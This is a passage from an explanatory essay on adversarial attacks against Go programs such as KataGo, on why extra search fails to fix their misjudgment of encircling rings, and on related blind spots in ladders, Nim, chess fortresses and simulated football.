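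The two accounts are compatible, since a faulty way of counting would be one reason why knowledge fails to carry over, but they imply different results from training. If a single counting error caused the whole problem, a network that learned to count correctly on one kind of ring would probably get most of the others right too. If the network has to learn the cases more or less separately, training on some rings would leave others misjudged. Wu noticed early on that KataGo was learning some kinds of ring position faster than others, which fits separate learning better.

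This version of Wu's account doesn't depend on convolution. It also comes closer to describing how the program differs from a human. A beginner who has learned to count liberties in short chains can count them round a ring by pointing at each empty intersection once. The method works for a group of any shape, so the beginner doesn't need to practise on rings first.

### Networks that learned from human games

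One could test whether self-play is responsible by training the same network twice, once on self-play and once on games between humans, and attacking both versions. If only the self-play version misjudged rings, self-play would be the likely cause, but if both did, the cause would have to be something they shared. Nobody appears to have run this full comparison, though one study comes close to doing half of it.

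Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks for the full-size board on a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem. Neither network learned from self-play. One was purely convolutional, with ten blocks. The other also had ten blocks, but three of them were transformer blocks placed among the convolutional ones. (The team includes two people named Wu, neither of whom is KataGo's author.)

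The researchers first had each network predict who would end up owning the stones of a ring, using 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo. Predictions ran from −1 for White to +1 for Black, so the squared error for a point could range from 0 to 4. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, which means its predictions were usually wrong and often confident. The mixed network's average was 1.07. Predicting 0 for every point, which favors neither player, would have scored exactly 1, so even the mixed network was far from reliable.

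They then had both networks play the adversary from positions in these games where a ring was already on the board, 30 times from each position. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

The first figure is evidence against the view that self-play is necessary for the blind spot. The convolutional network misjudged rings even though it learned from the games of strong human players. Unlike two copies of KataGo, these players know that a ring can die, so their games should give mostly correct results for such positions. But Wu estimates that fewer than 1,000 of the million training games contained a large ring whose survival was in any doubt, and captures of such rings must have been rarer still, because good players defend in time. The network apparently saw too few correct examples for them to help much.

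The evidence is limited because both networks were small and much weaker than the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked. Every test game began from a position where the attacker's plan was already going well, and a weak player might lose some of those games even if it judged the ring correctly. Ju and colleagues didn't play a matching set of games from positions with a broken ring, which would have shown how many losses had other causes. The ownership test is less open to this objection because it directly measures how the network judges the ring.

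The second figure shows that the design of the network matters too. Both networks trained on the same games, and the one with transformer blocks lost about a third as often. It was also the better player, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. But KataGo is far stronger than either and still loses to the attack, so a modest gain in general strength probably doesn't explain the difference. The transformer blocks more likely helped the network combine information from different parts of the ring.

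The mixed network may have done better than the transformer of Tseng and colleagues, which lost 78% of its games, because it faced an adversary trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues trained their adversary specifically against their transformer, and the mixed network might do much worse against an adversary trained to beat it. A mixture of the two kinds of block may also suit Go better than a pure transformer. In tests on the 9-by-9 board, Ju and colleagues found that a pure transformer won only 39.85% of its games against KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a convolutional network and 60.8% for the best mixture.

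Together, the experiments suggest that rare data is the cause all these programs share, and that the design of the network affects how bad the problem gets. Self-play may still contribute, both by keeping rings rare and by attaching wrong results to the few that appear. How much it contributes is unknown, because nobody has trained the mixed network or its convolutional counterpart on full-size self-play and then attacked it in the same way. Nor has anyone published a test of ring attacks on a Go program trained from the start against varied opponents, as AlphaStar was in StarCraft.

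KataGo's move to transformers won't settle whether the cause is rare data or the design of the network. KataGo added the first transformers to its main training run on 25 August 2026 and began switching self-play over to them. But that run already starts some games from ring positions, so if a transformer defended its rings well, the reason could be its design or those games. Separating the two would require another run without the ring positions.

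## Why does thinking longer not save the program?

Tree search should protect KataGo from its network's mistakes about rings, because the rules of Go determine when stones are captured, whatever the network predicts. Once the search reaches a position where the ring has been captured, the value network is scoring an ordinary position and usually gets it right.

With unlimited visits, the search would always find the right move, but nobody can wait that long. The bonus for rarely visited moves keeps growing until every legal move gets a visit, so the tree would eventually contain every possible game, played to the end. The winner of each game would then follow from the rules, and the value network's errors would no longer matter. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos about UCT, a closely related search method. In the worst case, the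 time UCT takes to settle on the right move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### What more search buys

Wang and colleagues ran their ring-capturing adversary against the same unpatched KataGo network at three search settings.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval | KataGo's time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% | about 1.5 seconds |
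| 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% | about 6 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% | over an hour |

The hour is the time on high-end consumer hardware, and the two shorter times are based on the same speed. Ten million visits is far more than programs normally use. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 when it beat top professionals.

The last two intervals overlap a lot, so 50 games at each setting can't show whether going from one million visits to ten million helped. The drop from 97.3% to 82% is too big to be luck, because an adversary with a 97.3% win rate would have lost one or two games in 50, and this one lost nine.

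The extra computation helps KataGo much less than expected. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as many visits normally make a KataGo network about 830 Elo points stronger. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million is roughly two such increases, so on that trend KataGo should gain over 1,600 points, and the adversary's win rate should fall below 1%. The win rate actually fell to 72%, which corresponds to a gain of about 460 points for KataGo. The trend may well flatten at such high visit counts, but the gap is very large.

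Even the modest improvement partly reflects the adversary's mistakes. Pelrine reviewed 50 games at one million visits. The adversary had lost nine of them, but in five of those nine it had reached a position it could have won by force and then let the ring escape. So KataGo had reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. The adversary's simplified model of KataGo gets less accurate as KataGo searches more. When the team let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while one needed 100,000.

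The team ran the ten-million-visit searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time. Using that many threads tends to make a program weaker for the same number of visits, so a slower search on one thread might have lost somewhat less often.

When the program lost, it still lost by wide margins. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight sample games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points.

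### Why the visits miss the capture

If $v_i$ is the correct value of position $i$ and $e_i$ is the network's error there, the search's average over the $n$ positions it has examined after a move is

$$Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i+e_i)$$

If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error in $Q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is one reason search normally helps so much. But if the network overrates the ring by the same amount in every position, the error in $Q$ stays at that amount, however large $n$ is.

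Only lines that reach the capture, or come close to it, can correct the average. Suppose Black is about to lose a ring and the search makes 1,000 visits after some irrelevant move. If 990 of them stop before the capture and return +0.98, while ten reach it and return −1, the average is still +0.96, which corresponds to an estimated 98% chance that Black wins.

With more visits, the search should shift towards the capturing line, because it picks White's moves by what is good for White. But first it has to find the line, and the policy network gives many of its moves little weight. Suppose each move in the line gets 20% of the visits that reach the position before it. A six-move line then gets about one visit in 16,000, and an eight-move line about one in 390,000. Each further move takes five times as many visits to reach, so going from 1,600 visits to ten million extends the search by only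 about five moves. If each move gets 2%, the same increase extends it by about two. Real shares change during a search, so these figures only show how quickly the number of visits needed grows.

Before the search has found any capture, it values the move that saves the ring and a wasted move elsewhere equally, at +0.98. The saving move starts with a low probability, so the search favors the wasted one. When it finds that this move loses, it switches to another wasted move, still valued at +0.98, and has to find the same capture again. It may have to reject many moves this way before it chooses the saving move.

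Black can also delay the capture by making a threat elsewhere that White has to answer. This adds two moves to the line without making the ring any safer, and may push the capture deeper than the search can reach, in which case the threat looks like a solution. Chess programmers have long known this as the horizon effect.

Selective search had trouble with traps before Go programs used neural networks. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that traps, which are moves that give the opponent a fairly simple win, are common in chess even in grandmaster games. A systematic search finds the short ones by trying every reply, but a search that concentrates on promising moves can skip the one reply that wins. In Go, a systematic search takes a lot of computation. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are eight million sequences of three moves and about 64 trillion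 of six.

### Testing the search on lost games

Win rates can't fully separate better judgement from other effects of search. KataGo might just form fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to someone who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, but is no better at recognizing them. The team therefore also tested single positions.

Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. In each he found the last position where KataGo could still have won, preferring positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. KataGo searched these positions again with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000, in seven at 250,000 and in eight at 500,000. In one of the remaining two, it kept choosing moves that only postponed the decision.

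More search does improve KataGo's judgement of rings, and some users have enough computing power for it. But the earlier adversary had trained only against victims that made up to 256 visits, while the finished one had trained against up to 131,072 and set deeper traps. The team sampled 25 wins by each version and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to the capture. The average was 6.4 for the earlier adversary, playing against 1,600 visits, and 8.4 for the finished one, playing against ten million. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The deepest traps may be overrepresented in games that KataGo lost despite so much search, but the adversary won most of its games at this setting, so this probably explains little of the difference.

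KataGo can miss the danger even when it doesn't need to search deeply. In six of the earlier adversary's 25 games, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. KataGo found the right move in none of these positions at 5,000 visits, in two at 50,000 and in five at 500,000. The sixth took more than a million. Since there are only about eight million three-move sequences, the policy network's guidance was saving very little work, and may have been steering the search away from the right move.

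The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it one billion visits on each, which is over four days for one move at the speed in the table. It chose a losing move in all five. Taking positions from games it had already lost made the test harder, but a decent amateur would still be expected to save the ring.

### What the win estimates show

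KataGo's win estimates during a lost game also suggest that it detects the danger only when the capture is imminent. They often stay above 99% until one move before the ring is captured. By then the ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves, so KataGo has already missed the move that would have saved it.

The estimate would collapse suddenly if the network kept scoring the ring as safe until the search reached the capture. If the network's score for the ring worsened as White filled the liberties, the estimate would fall gradually instead. The swings in some games also fit this explanation. The game whose estimate kept jumping between 99% and below 1% was in the middle of a ko, a fight in which both sides keep recapturing a single stone and play threats elsewhere in between. Each threat may have moved the capture in or out of the search's reach, though nobody has checked this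 move by move.

The adversary's estimates change much more slowly over the same games and are less confident. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's, so KataGo's problem can't be that its network is too small. The adversary has trained on many games in which rings die, and KataGo has not. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the adversary's network predicts the result against KataGo in particular. It could predict a win because KataGo usually fails to defend, without correctly evaluating whether the ring would survive good play.

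Wu found more direct evidence by testing the networks of three other programs on ring positions without any search. Both their move probabilities and their value estimates were badly wrong, so the error is in the network before the search begins. The search works as designed, but it uses those probabilities to choose which moves to explore and those estimates to score the resulting positions.

### Blind spots that search does repair

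Search is much better at fixing errors with immediate consequences. It defeats the passing exploit within a few dozen visits, because looking one move ahead is enough to get the true result under the rules. Wang and colleagues also tried an even simpler attack, a program that places stones at random on the outermost free lines of the board. As White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo without search. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to an opponent that played random moves. With four visits per move, both networks became very hard to beat this way. Premature passing probably caused these losses too, since random play stopped winning once the team restricted when KataGo could pass.

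Lan, Zhang and colleagues measured how search affects another kind of error in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and looked for positions where adding one or two pointless stones made KataGo choose a losing move. With two added stones, they found such a position in every game when KataGo made up to 25 visits per move, but in only 68% of games at 50 visits. With one stone, the figure was 84% without search, rose to 100% at five visits, and fell to 21% at 50. A very small search can apparently make KataGo more vulnerable, though the sample was only 19 games.

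No opponent could use this directly, because players can't add stones to both sides. Wang and colleagues also object that KataGo's network receives the recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move itself. But the experiment does show that a little search removes many of the obvious blunders and leaves subtler ones. Amateur players recognized all the sampled mistakes that the network made alone, but only 70% of those it made with search. The ring is unusual because the mistake persists even after millions of visits, yet an amateur can see it.

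Search doesn't always protect a program from attacks on short blind spots if the attacker has trained against search. The passing adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, which may be part of why it failed so quickly against search. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against AlphaZero with search, and it found an exploit at every setting they tried, though finding one took much longer with more visits. According to the preprint of their paper, the attacker's success in Go came from end-of-game scoring with dead stones left on the board, so its exploit resembled the passing exploit more than the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues found that the gift attack, a trick two or three moves deep that works on newer KataGo networks, also fades faster than ring attacks as visits increase, but it still won 91% of games at 512 visits.

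### Relying on extra computation

Tseng and colleagues suggest judging a program partly by whether it can overcome its weaknesses *efficiently* when it gets more computation at play time. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked does badly by this standard, because it still lost 72% of its games when it used about 2,400 times as many visits.

Extra search is still worthwhile if it takes little compute. It removes most of the shallow errors, increases the compute needed to train an attack, and lowers the loss rate against an attacker who isn't prepared for it. But a low loss rate against one attacker is little evidence of how the program will do against the next, because a new attacker can train against the longer search and set traps that take a few more moves to spring. Adding each of those moves takes the attacker little effort, while the defender may need many times more visits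 to see past it. The fault itself remains until the network learns to judge rings correctly.

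## Do other tactics and other games show the same pattern?

The trouble with rings could be specific to one shape in one game. But if self-play leaves gaps because it stops visiting whole lines of play, other tactics and other games should have gaps too. Those gaps should lie in positions that the program rarely reaches in its own games, and they should shrink when training starts from those positions. If the problem were instead a rule that is hard for a network to learn, the program would keep getting it wrong even in positions it often meets.

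### Ladders

A ladder is a long chase. Black extends a stone that has one liberty left, which gives it two. White fills one of them, Black extends again, and the black chain zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, White captures the whole chain. If it runs into another black stone on the way, Black usually escapes, and White is left with weak stones to defend. So a single stone in the far corner can decide the fight. Beginners learn early to read ladders by tracing the diagonal with their eyes.

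Early self-play programs were surprisingly bad at ladders. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind noted that ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but that the program learned them only much later in its training. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them.

Ladders are probably difficult because of their length. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason, because possible ladders come up in so many games. The search needs at least 50 visits to reach the end of a 50-move chase, and usually far more. If every forced move gets 90% of the visits that reach the position before it, about one visit in 190 reaches the end. At 80%, it's about one in 70,000. The network could make this search unnecessary, but only by relating stones at opposite ends of the board along one particular diagonal.

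KataGo gets round the problem with hand-written code that reads out the ladders in each position and marks the stones that a chase would capture. The network receives these marks as part of its input. It still has to estimate what a stone in a ladder's path would be worth later, but ladders no longer give opponents a reliable way to beat KataGo. Giving the network the result of the calculation fixed this weakness, as one would expect if the calculation was the hard part.

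### The flying dagger

The corner sequence that Shin Jinseo chose in Seoul is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, named after a Chinese professional. It follows an invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection on the third line from both edges. *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), a forum post, suggests that the sequence may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older sequences notorious for their variations. The post uses a specially trained program to explore some of the flying dagger's surprising tactics, and describes some lines as very difficult or outright blind spots even for AIs.

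The sequence itself is not rare, but self-play can miss a good move deep inside it if an early network gave that move a tiny probability and later searches did not explore it. KataGo's developers addressed this problem by adding positions from human games and other outside sources to the training. According to *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release page for some of KataGo's networks, 5% to 10% of the training data for these networks used such positions. Some came with a hint, an unexpected move that might be good, and training made the search examine that move more deeply. KataGo still played out every game against itself to determine whether the move worked.

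Early KataGo networks had trouble with the flying dagger until the developers added such positions to the training, which fits the idea of dropped lines well. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much of the improvement came from the new positions and how much from the extra search. Long variations also make it hard to choose starting positions. When Jane Street trained KataGo on a famous Go problem, the number of variations grew so fast with each move that picking positions uniformly would have produced mostly finished fights, so the team weighted the choice to make every move number about equally likely.

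But the flying dagger is only a borderline blind spot, because strong humans find these lines hard too. A professional who has studied them can take advantage of a program's mistake, as Ryan Li did against the transformer, but a club player who hasn't would probably make a mistake before the program did.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a much stranger error in KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. They trained a new adversary against this network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on rings, hoping it would explore. The new adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 visits at which they consider the network superhuman. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training the network.

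The attack depends on KataGo giving away two stones for nothing. Imagine three points in a row, with a white stone in the middle and the other two empty. Black's stones surround the left and middle points, and White's surround the right one. KataGo, playing White, fills the left point. Its two stones now have one liberty, the right point, so Black plays there and captures both. The middle point is now the capturing stone's only liberty. If White could capture that stone by playing there, the board would look the same as it did before White filled the left point.

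Under positional superko, the strict rule against repeating a board position, White may not recapture. Black gets another move and can use it to make a second eye for a group that was dead. (Situational superko, a milder version that also depends on whose turn it is, would allow the recapture because it would now be Black's turn.) Even if White could recapture, the gift would achieve nothing, because White would be back in the same position with Black to move, as if White had passed.

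In a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and did so repeatedly afterwards. At move 344 this was no longer harmless, and the adversary took the two stones and then made a second eye, which brought a group back to life. The same thing happened on the other side of the board at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

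Wu thinks the network has learned a pattern that is nearly always right. The choice of superko rule affects the correct move in only a tiny fraction of positions. Shapes like the one in the gift attack come up reasonably often in real games, but usually with a different order of moves, so superko doesn't matter and the shape is harmless. When Wu looked at the network's raw outputs in these positions, changing the superko rule didn't change its predictions.

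That is fairly direct evidence, and it makes the gift quite different from a neglected move. KataGo's network favors the move and plays it repeatedly, but it has rarely encountered the exception in which the move loses. One of the network's inputs does mark moves that superko forbids, as Tseng and colleagues point out. But a forbidden recapture can only appear in that input after White has lost the two stones, and the network has to predict it two moves earlier.

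Search corrects this error, like other shallow errors, more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. Pelrine could repeat the gift attack by hand only when KataGo didn't search at all. At 256 and 512 visits he could easily set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. He suspects that the attacker also has to balance the rest of the board so that KataGo rates no other move much higher. This makes sense if the network treats the gift as a harmless way to pass.

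### Two pointless stones

Lan and colleagues added pointless stones to positions from 99 games between programs, between professionals, and between programs and professionals. Each added stone had to lie inside territory that one side already owned. It also had to be no more useful than a pass, to within 10 percentage points of winning chance, as estimated by a stronger examiner, KataGo with 800 visits. Three amateurs agreed after a short look that the stones were pointless in 90% of a sample.

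In the 19 AlphaGo Zero games used to test search, two such stones could cause errors in KataGo's value estimates as well as its choice of move. Even at 50 visits, the stones caused an error of at least 50 percentage points in its estimated chance of winning in 58% of the games.

Such positions are unnatural, and Lan and colleagues say they had no way to steer a real game into them. They also found that KataGo's network relies too much on the latest move, which may explain the errors. When they averaged its move probabilities over two versions of the same position, with different moves listed as the latest, the attack's success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

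In normal play the latest move almost always has a purpose, so paying attention to it is a good habit. A program trained on strong human games would probably learn the same habit. These mistakes show that a program can be superhuman without learning to play well from every legal position, but they don't show that anything useful was lost through self-play.

The same method worked in NoGo, a game played with Go stones in which capturing is illegal. In 10 of 20 games, Lan and colleagues found a position where an AlphaZero-style network without search made a serious mistake that an older kind of program could recognize. The network had won all 1,000 of its games against that program.

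### Nim, where the right answer is known

Unlike in Go, where nobody knows perfect play, anyone can work out the right moves in Nim with pencil and paper, so we can tell for certain how often a program is wrong. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose the heaps hold 2, 3 and 4 counters. Write each heap as a sum of different powers of two, so that 3 becomes 2 + 1, while 2 and 4 stay as they are. Together the heaps contain one 4, two 2s and one 1. A player wants to leave an even number of each. Here the only way is to take three counters from the heap of 4, which leaves 2, 3 and 1, with two 2s and two 1s. The opponent can change only one heap, so any reply makes at least one of these numbers odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. An empty board has zero of everything,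 so the first player eventually takes the last counter. Mathematicians write the test as a "nim-sum", which is zero when every power of two appears an even number of times:

$$2 \oplus 3 \oplus 4 = 5, \qquad 2 \oplus 3 \oplus 1 = 0$$

In this Nim position, eight of the nine legal moves lose. With one heap hidden, the rest of the board gives no clue about who is winning, whereas half of a Go or chess board usually gives some.

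Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and distinguished two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds a best move in every position that can arise. Their extreme example has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, and after that neither player has a real choice. A program can become a champion by memorizing this one move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the heap of 2 remains but some heaps of 1 are gone, which requires telling whether the number of heaps of 1 left is odd or even.

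Their program showed this gap on a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the starting position, it gave the only winning move, removing the whole heap of 9, a probability of 97.9%. If the opponent moves first and makes the losing move of taking two counters from the heap of 7, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the program gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million visits, it still hadn't found the right move.

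The visit shares that Zhou and Riis report show why. The winning move had received only one visit after 65,536, and about nine after four million. The value network already rated taking eight as a near-certain loss, so the search was free to try other moves. If the first visit to the winning move had returned a good estimate, the search would have gone back to it at once, so the value network must have been wrong about that move too.

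Self-play was reaching most of this board's positions often enough, but the network was failing to learn from them. The result looks like a dropped line because a program that nearly always opens with the same move will seldom see positions that follow a different one. The board has only 3,840 positions, and as a control Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a plain table that stores a separate entry for each one, then trained it by self-play in the same way. The table's preferred moves were right about twice as often as the network's, and its accuracy reached about 80%. A table can't generalize, so it can only have learned these answers by visiting the positions.

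The network got worse as the number of heaps increased. Its value estimates correctly predicted the winner about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about half the time with seven, which is no better than guessing.

A second control is less convincing. Zhou and Riis gave each player their own heaps, and the same program learned to play well within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, which almost any program could learn. Their network was also small, and it read the heaps in sequence although their order doesn't matter.

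Chomp, the game with the poisoned square, belongs to the same family as Nim because both players always have the same moves available. Kong and colleagues found that in test games on square boards, where the winner can leave two equal arms and then copy the opponent, an ordinary AlphaZero-style program found a winning move whenever one existed. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, it typically got the first move wrong. When they added correct moves from a solver to the training, the program made no mistakes in 60 full games on the larger board. So at least in Chomp, the network could learn good play when it had better examples.

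Even that program was a champion but not an expert, since it chose a right move in only 29 of 35 random positions on the same board.

Riis has proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one, so that it can learn to undo the opponent's last change to the balance. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that sees only one Nim position stays near chance, while one that sees two can learn. But a similar change that Kong and colleagues tried in Chomp didn't help. On the 9-by-10 board, the share of correct moves fell from 60.9% to 48.3%.

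### Chess fortresses

A fortress in chess is a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into, even with many extra pieces. Programs often misjudge fortresses because extra pieces nearly always win. In a famous example that the mathematician Roger Penrose published in 2017, Black has a queen, rooks and other strong pieces, but they are so awkwardly placed that White can draw by moving the king around on the light squares. An experienced player can easily hold the draw, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, while strong programs give Black a clear advantage.

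Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 fortresses and Penrose-type positions to find out what makes such puzzles hard. A retrained AlphaZero solved 3.64% of them with a million visits each. The retraining was quick and produced a weaker player than the original, so this figure may slightly understate what the original could solve. In Penrose's own position, the network alone predicted a win for White, but the search predicted a loss.

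They then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzles, without telling it the solutions, and the share it solved rose to 96.23%, so the network could learn these positions. What it learned carried over to similar puzzles. When they trained it on a random part of the collection and tested it on the rest, it solved 88.24%. But the learning hardly carried over to a different kind of puzzle, and when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 11.76%.

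The team tried the same approach on a smaller set of puzzles that need several correct moves in a row. Starting from the puzzles raised AlphaZero's score from 11.76% to 76.47%. Adding positions from partway through the solutions raised it to 88.23%, and choosing moves more randomly raised it to 94.11%. Long solutions therefore create their own exploration problem, as the flying dagger does.

Self-play from the puzzles helped a great deal, as we would expect if earlier self-play had dropped those lines. But people composed many of these positions to fool computers, and ordinary games between good players would hardly ever reach them, so self-play may never have explored those lines in the first place. An opponent would also struggle to steer a program into such a position, whereas KataGo's opponents can aim for a ring from the first moves.

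The paper's main experiment used none of these puzzles in training. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten players that share one network, with a label identifying the current player. All but one of the players earn a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. Every player searches for a solution to each puzzle, and a simple rule then picks one of their answers, such as the one with the highest estimated value. Quanta Magazine reports that this version solved twice as many of the multi-step puzzles as AlphaZero and more than half of the Penrose set. In ordinary games it was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

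So variety seems to fill some gaps that nobody has pointed out to the program. The puzzle scores need to be read with care, though, because some count a puzzle as solved if any of the players finds the answer, and in a real game nobody would know which player to trust. Part of the gain came from having several attempts, since separately trained copies of plain AlphaZero solved more puzzles together than one did alone.

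Some chess mistakes of this kind happen in actual games rather than composed puzzles. Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a game against Stockfish 12, a leading conventional program. According to Zhou and Riis, Leela still couldn't find the checkmate after more than a million search visits. Its policy network had given the first move a probability of 16.5%, so the search certainly examined that move. If the search failed because it neglected some moves, they must come later in the sequence.

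### A football team that always sprints

In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that controls ten outfield players in simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero learned through self-play, with hand-made practice scenarios and extra rewards, over 45 days on a large computer cluster. It was the strongest program for this game at the time, but not necessarily superhuman.

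The search for weaknesses started from random arrangements of the players and the ball, and kept changing them slightly. In each arrangement, a weaker team played one side against TiZero. This team was either one of 48 earlier versions of TiZero or one of three simple built-in bots. An arrangement scored highly if the weaker team did better from it than TiZero did when playing itself from the same position. For each weaker team, the search divided the pitch into 160 areas and kept the highest-scoring arrangement it found with the ball in each area.

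TiZero did slightly better than the weaker teams on random arrangements, but on the ones the search selected, a weaker team did better about 90% of the time. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were obviously offside, sometimes shot into their own goal, and took shots from narrow angles when a teammate was in a better position. In one arrangement, an opponent with the ball walked past three defenders and scored.

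The numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. The simulation is partly random, each score averaged only four repetitions, and the method kept the highest scores, so it will have kept some that were high by chance. The arrangements also came from a computer search, and nobody has shown that an opponent could create them in a match.

TiZero's defenders learned to block opponents instead of tackling them, which fails against an attacker who walks. TiZero's players always sprint, so in recent self-play its defenders would have faced only sprinting attackers. If that is why they fail, self-play dropped slow attacks, and with them the defenders' practice against them. DeepMind trained AlphaStar against exploiters to find this kind of weakness. Samvelyan didn't count how often slow attackers appeared in TiZero's training, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't account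 for the offside passes and own goals, since offside and the position of one's own goal matter in every match.

### Which cases support the idea of dropped lines?

| Case | Most likely main cause | Evidence that self-play drops useful lines? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders | A long calculation that is hard to learn | No |
| Flying dagger | Good moves that start with a low probability | Yes |
| Gift attack | A rare exception to a common pattern | Very little |
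| Pointless added stones | Too much reliance on the latest move | No |
| Nim with five heaps | A rule that is hard for the network to learn | No |
| Chess fortresses | Positions that ordinary games hardly ever reach | Weak |
| Walking attacker in football | A style missing from self-play | Probably |
| Other football mistakes | Unknown | No |

Ladders and Nim suggest that dropped lines don't explain every failure, because the programs had often met this material and still made mistakes. Lan's edited positions and most of the chess puzzles are weak evidence about self-play, because no sensible player would reach them and a program could miss them however it had learned the game. The gift attack is more like the ring because a real opponent can bring it about, but in that case the network relies too heavily on a familiar shape.

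The flying dagger is the best evidence for this pattern outside the ring attack, and the walking attacker may be another example. In both cases, sensible play can lead to the positions, but the program's own playing habits probably kept them out of its training.

The ring is an unusually bad case of a wider pattern. An opponent can steer the game towards it from an empty board, an amateur can see the danger, and millions of visits often don't help the AI. Each of the other Go weaknesses lacks at least one of these features. Strong humans also struggle with the flying dagger, the gift attack fails at high visit counts, and nobody can force an opponent to play Lan's pointless stones.

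## Does a gap that no beginner has mean the program understands nothing?

KataGo makes the same mistake with rings game after game, even with far more search than it normally uses. Tiredness and carelessness don't explain this, though people usually blame them when a strong human player overlooks something a beginner would see. Some observers have concluded that the program never understood Go and that its wins over professionals had hidden this. The dispute is partly about what "understand" means, but the rival views also lead to different predictions about where KataGo should go wrong, how it should react when one stone changes, and what its network should contain.

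### Three views of the same mistake

In February 2023, just after the news of Pelrine's wins, Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about deep learning, wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered "whether AlphaGo really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on huge amounts of data. In particular, he had wondered how well it would cope with strange styles of play. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the attack paper, as saying that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

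In July 2023, Russell told senators that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). As evidence, he said that an average human player could beat Go programs rated far above the best humans. This is an overstatement, because Pelrine was close to the top amateur rank and the attack takes skill. But an average player can avoid the trap, which is enough to support Russell's argument.

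Neither man says in these statements that KataGo has no concept of a group. Tseng and colleagues come closer when they write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". The case for saying KataGo lacks the concept is that the rules define a group and its liberties in the same way for every shape. Anyone who understands the definition can apply it to a shape they have never seen, and that ability is much of what having a concept means. KataGo can't do this with a ring, so perhaps it never had the concept, only a set of cues that give the same answer in nearly every position that comes up. Its wins over professionals couldn't reveal the difference, because their games hardly ever contain a ring in danger.

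David Wu thinks KataGo's method for judging groups works well but has a gap. If he is right that the network counts liberties with running totals, its counts match the rules except on large rings, and ordinary games provide almost no training pressure to learn the exact method.

Some readers of the attack paper saw KataGo's failure with the ring as evidence against the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Go has few rules and liberties are central to it, so if learners converge on any concept, one would expect them to converge on liberties. Wu replied that a nearly correct version of the concept was simpler to compute. On his view, KataGo is like a child who has only multiplied positive whole numbers and believes that multiplying never makes a number smaller. The child will get one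 half times six wrong, but it would be odd to say that the child knows nothing about multiplication.

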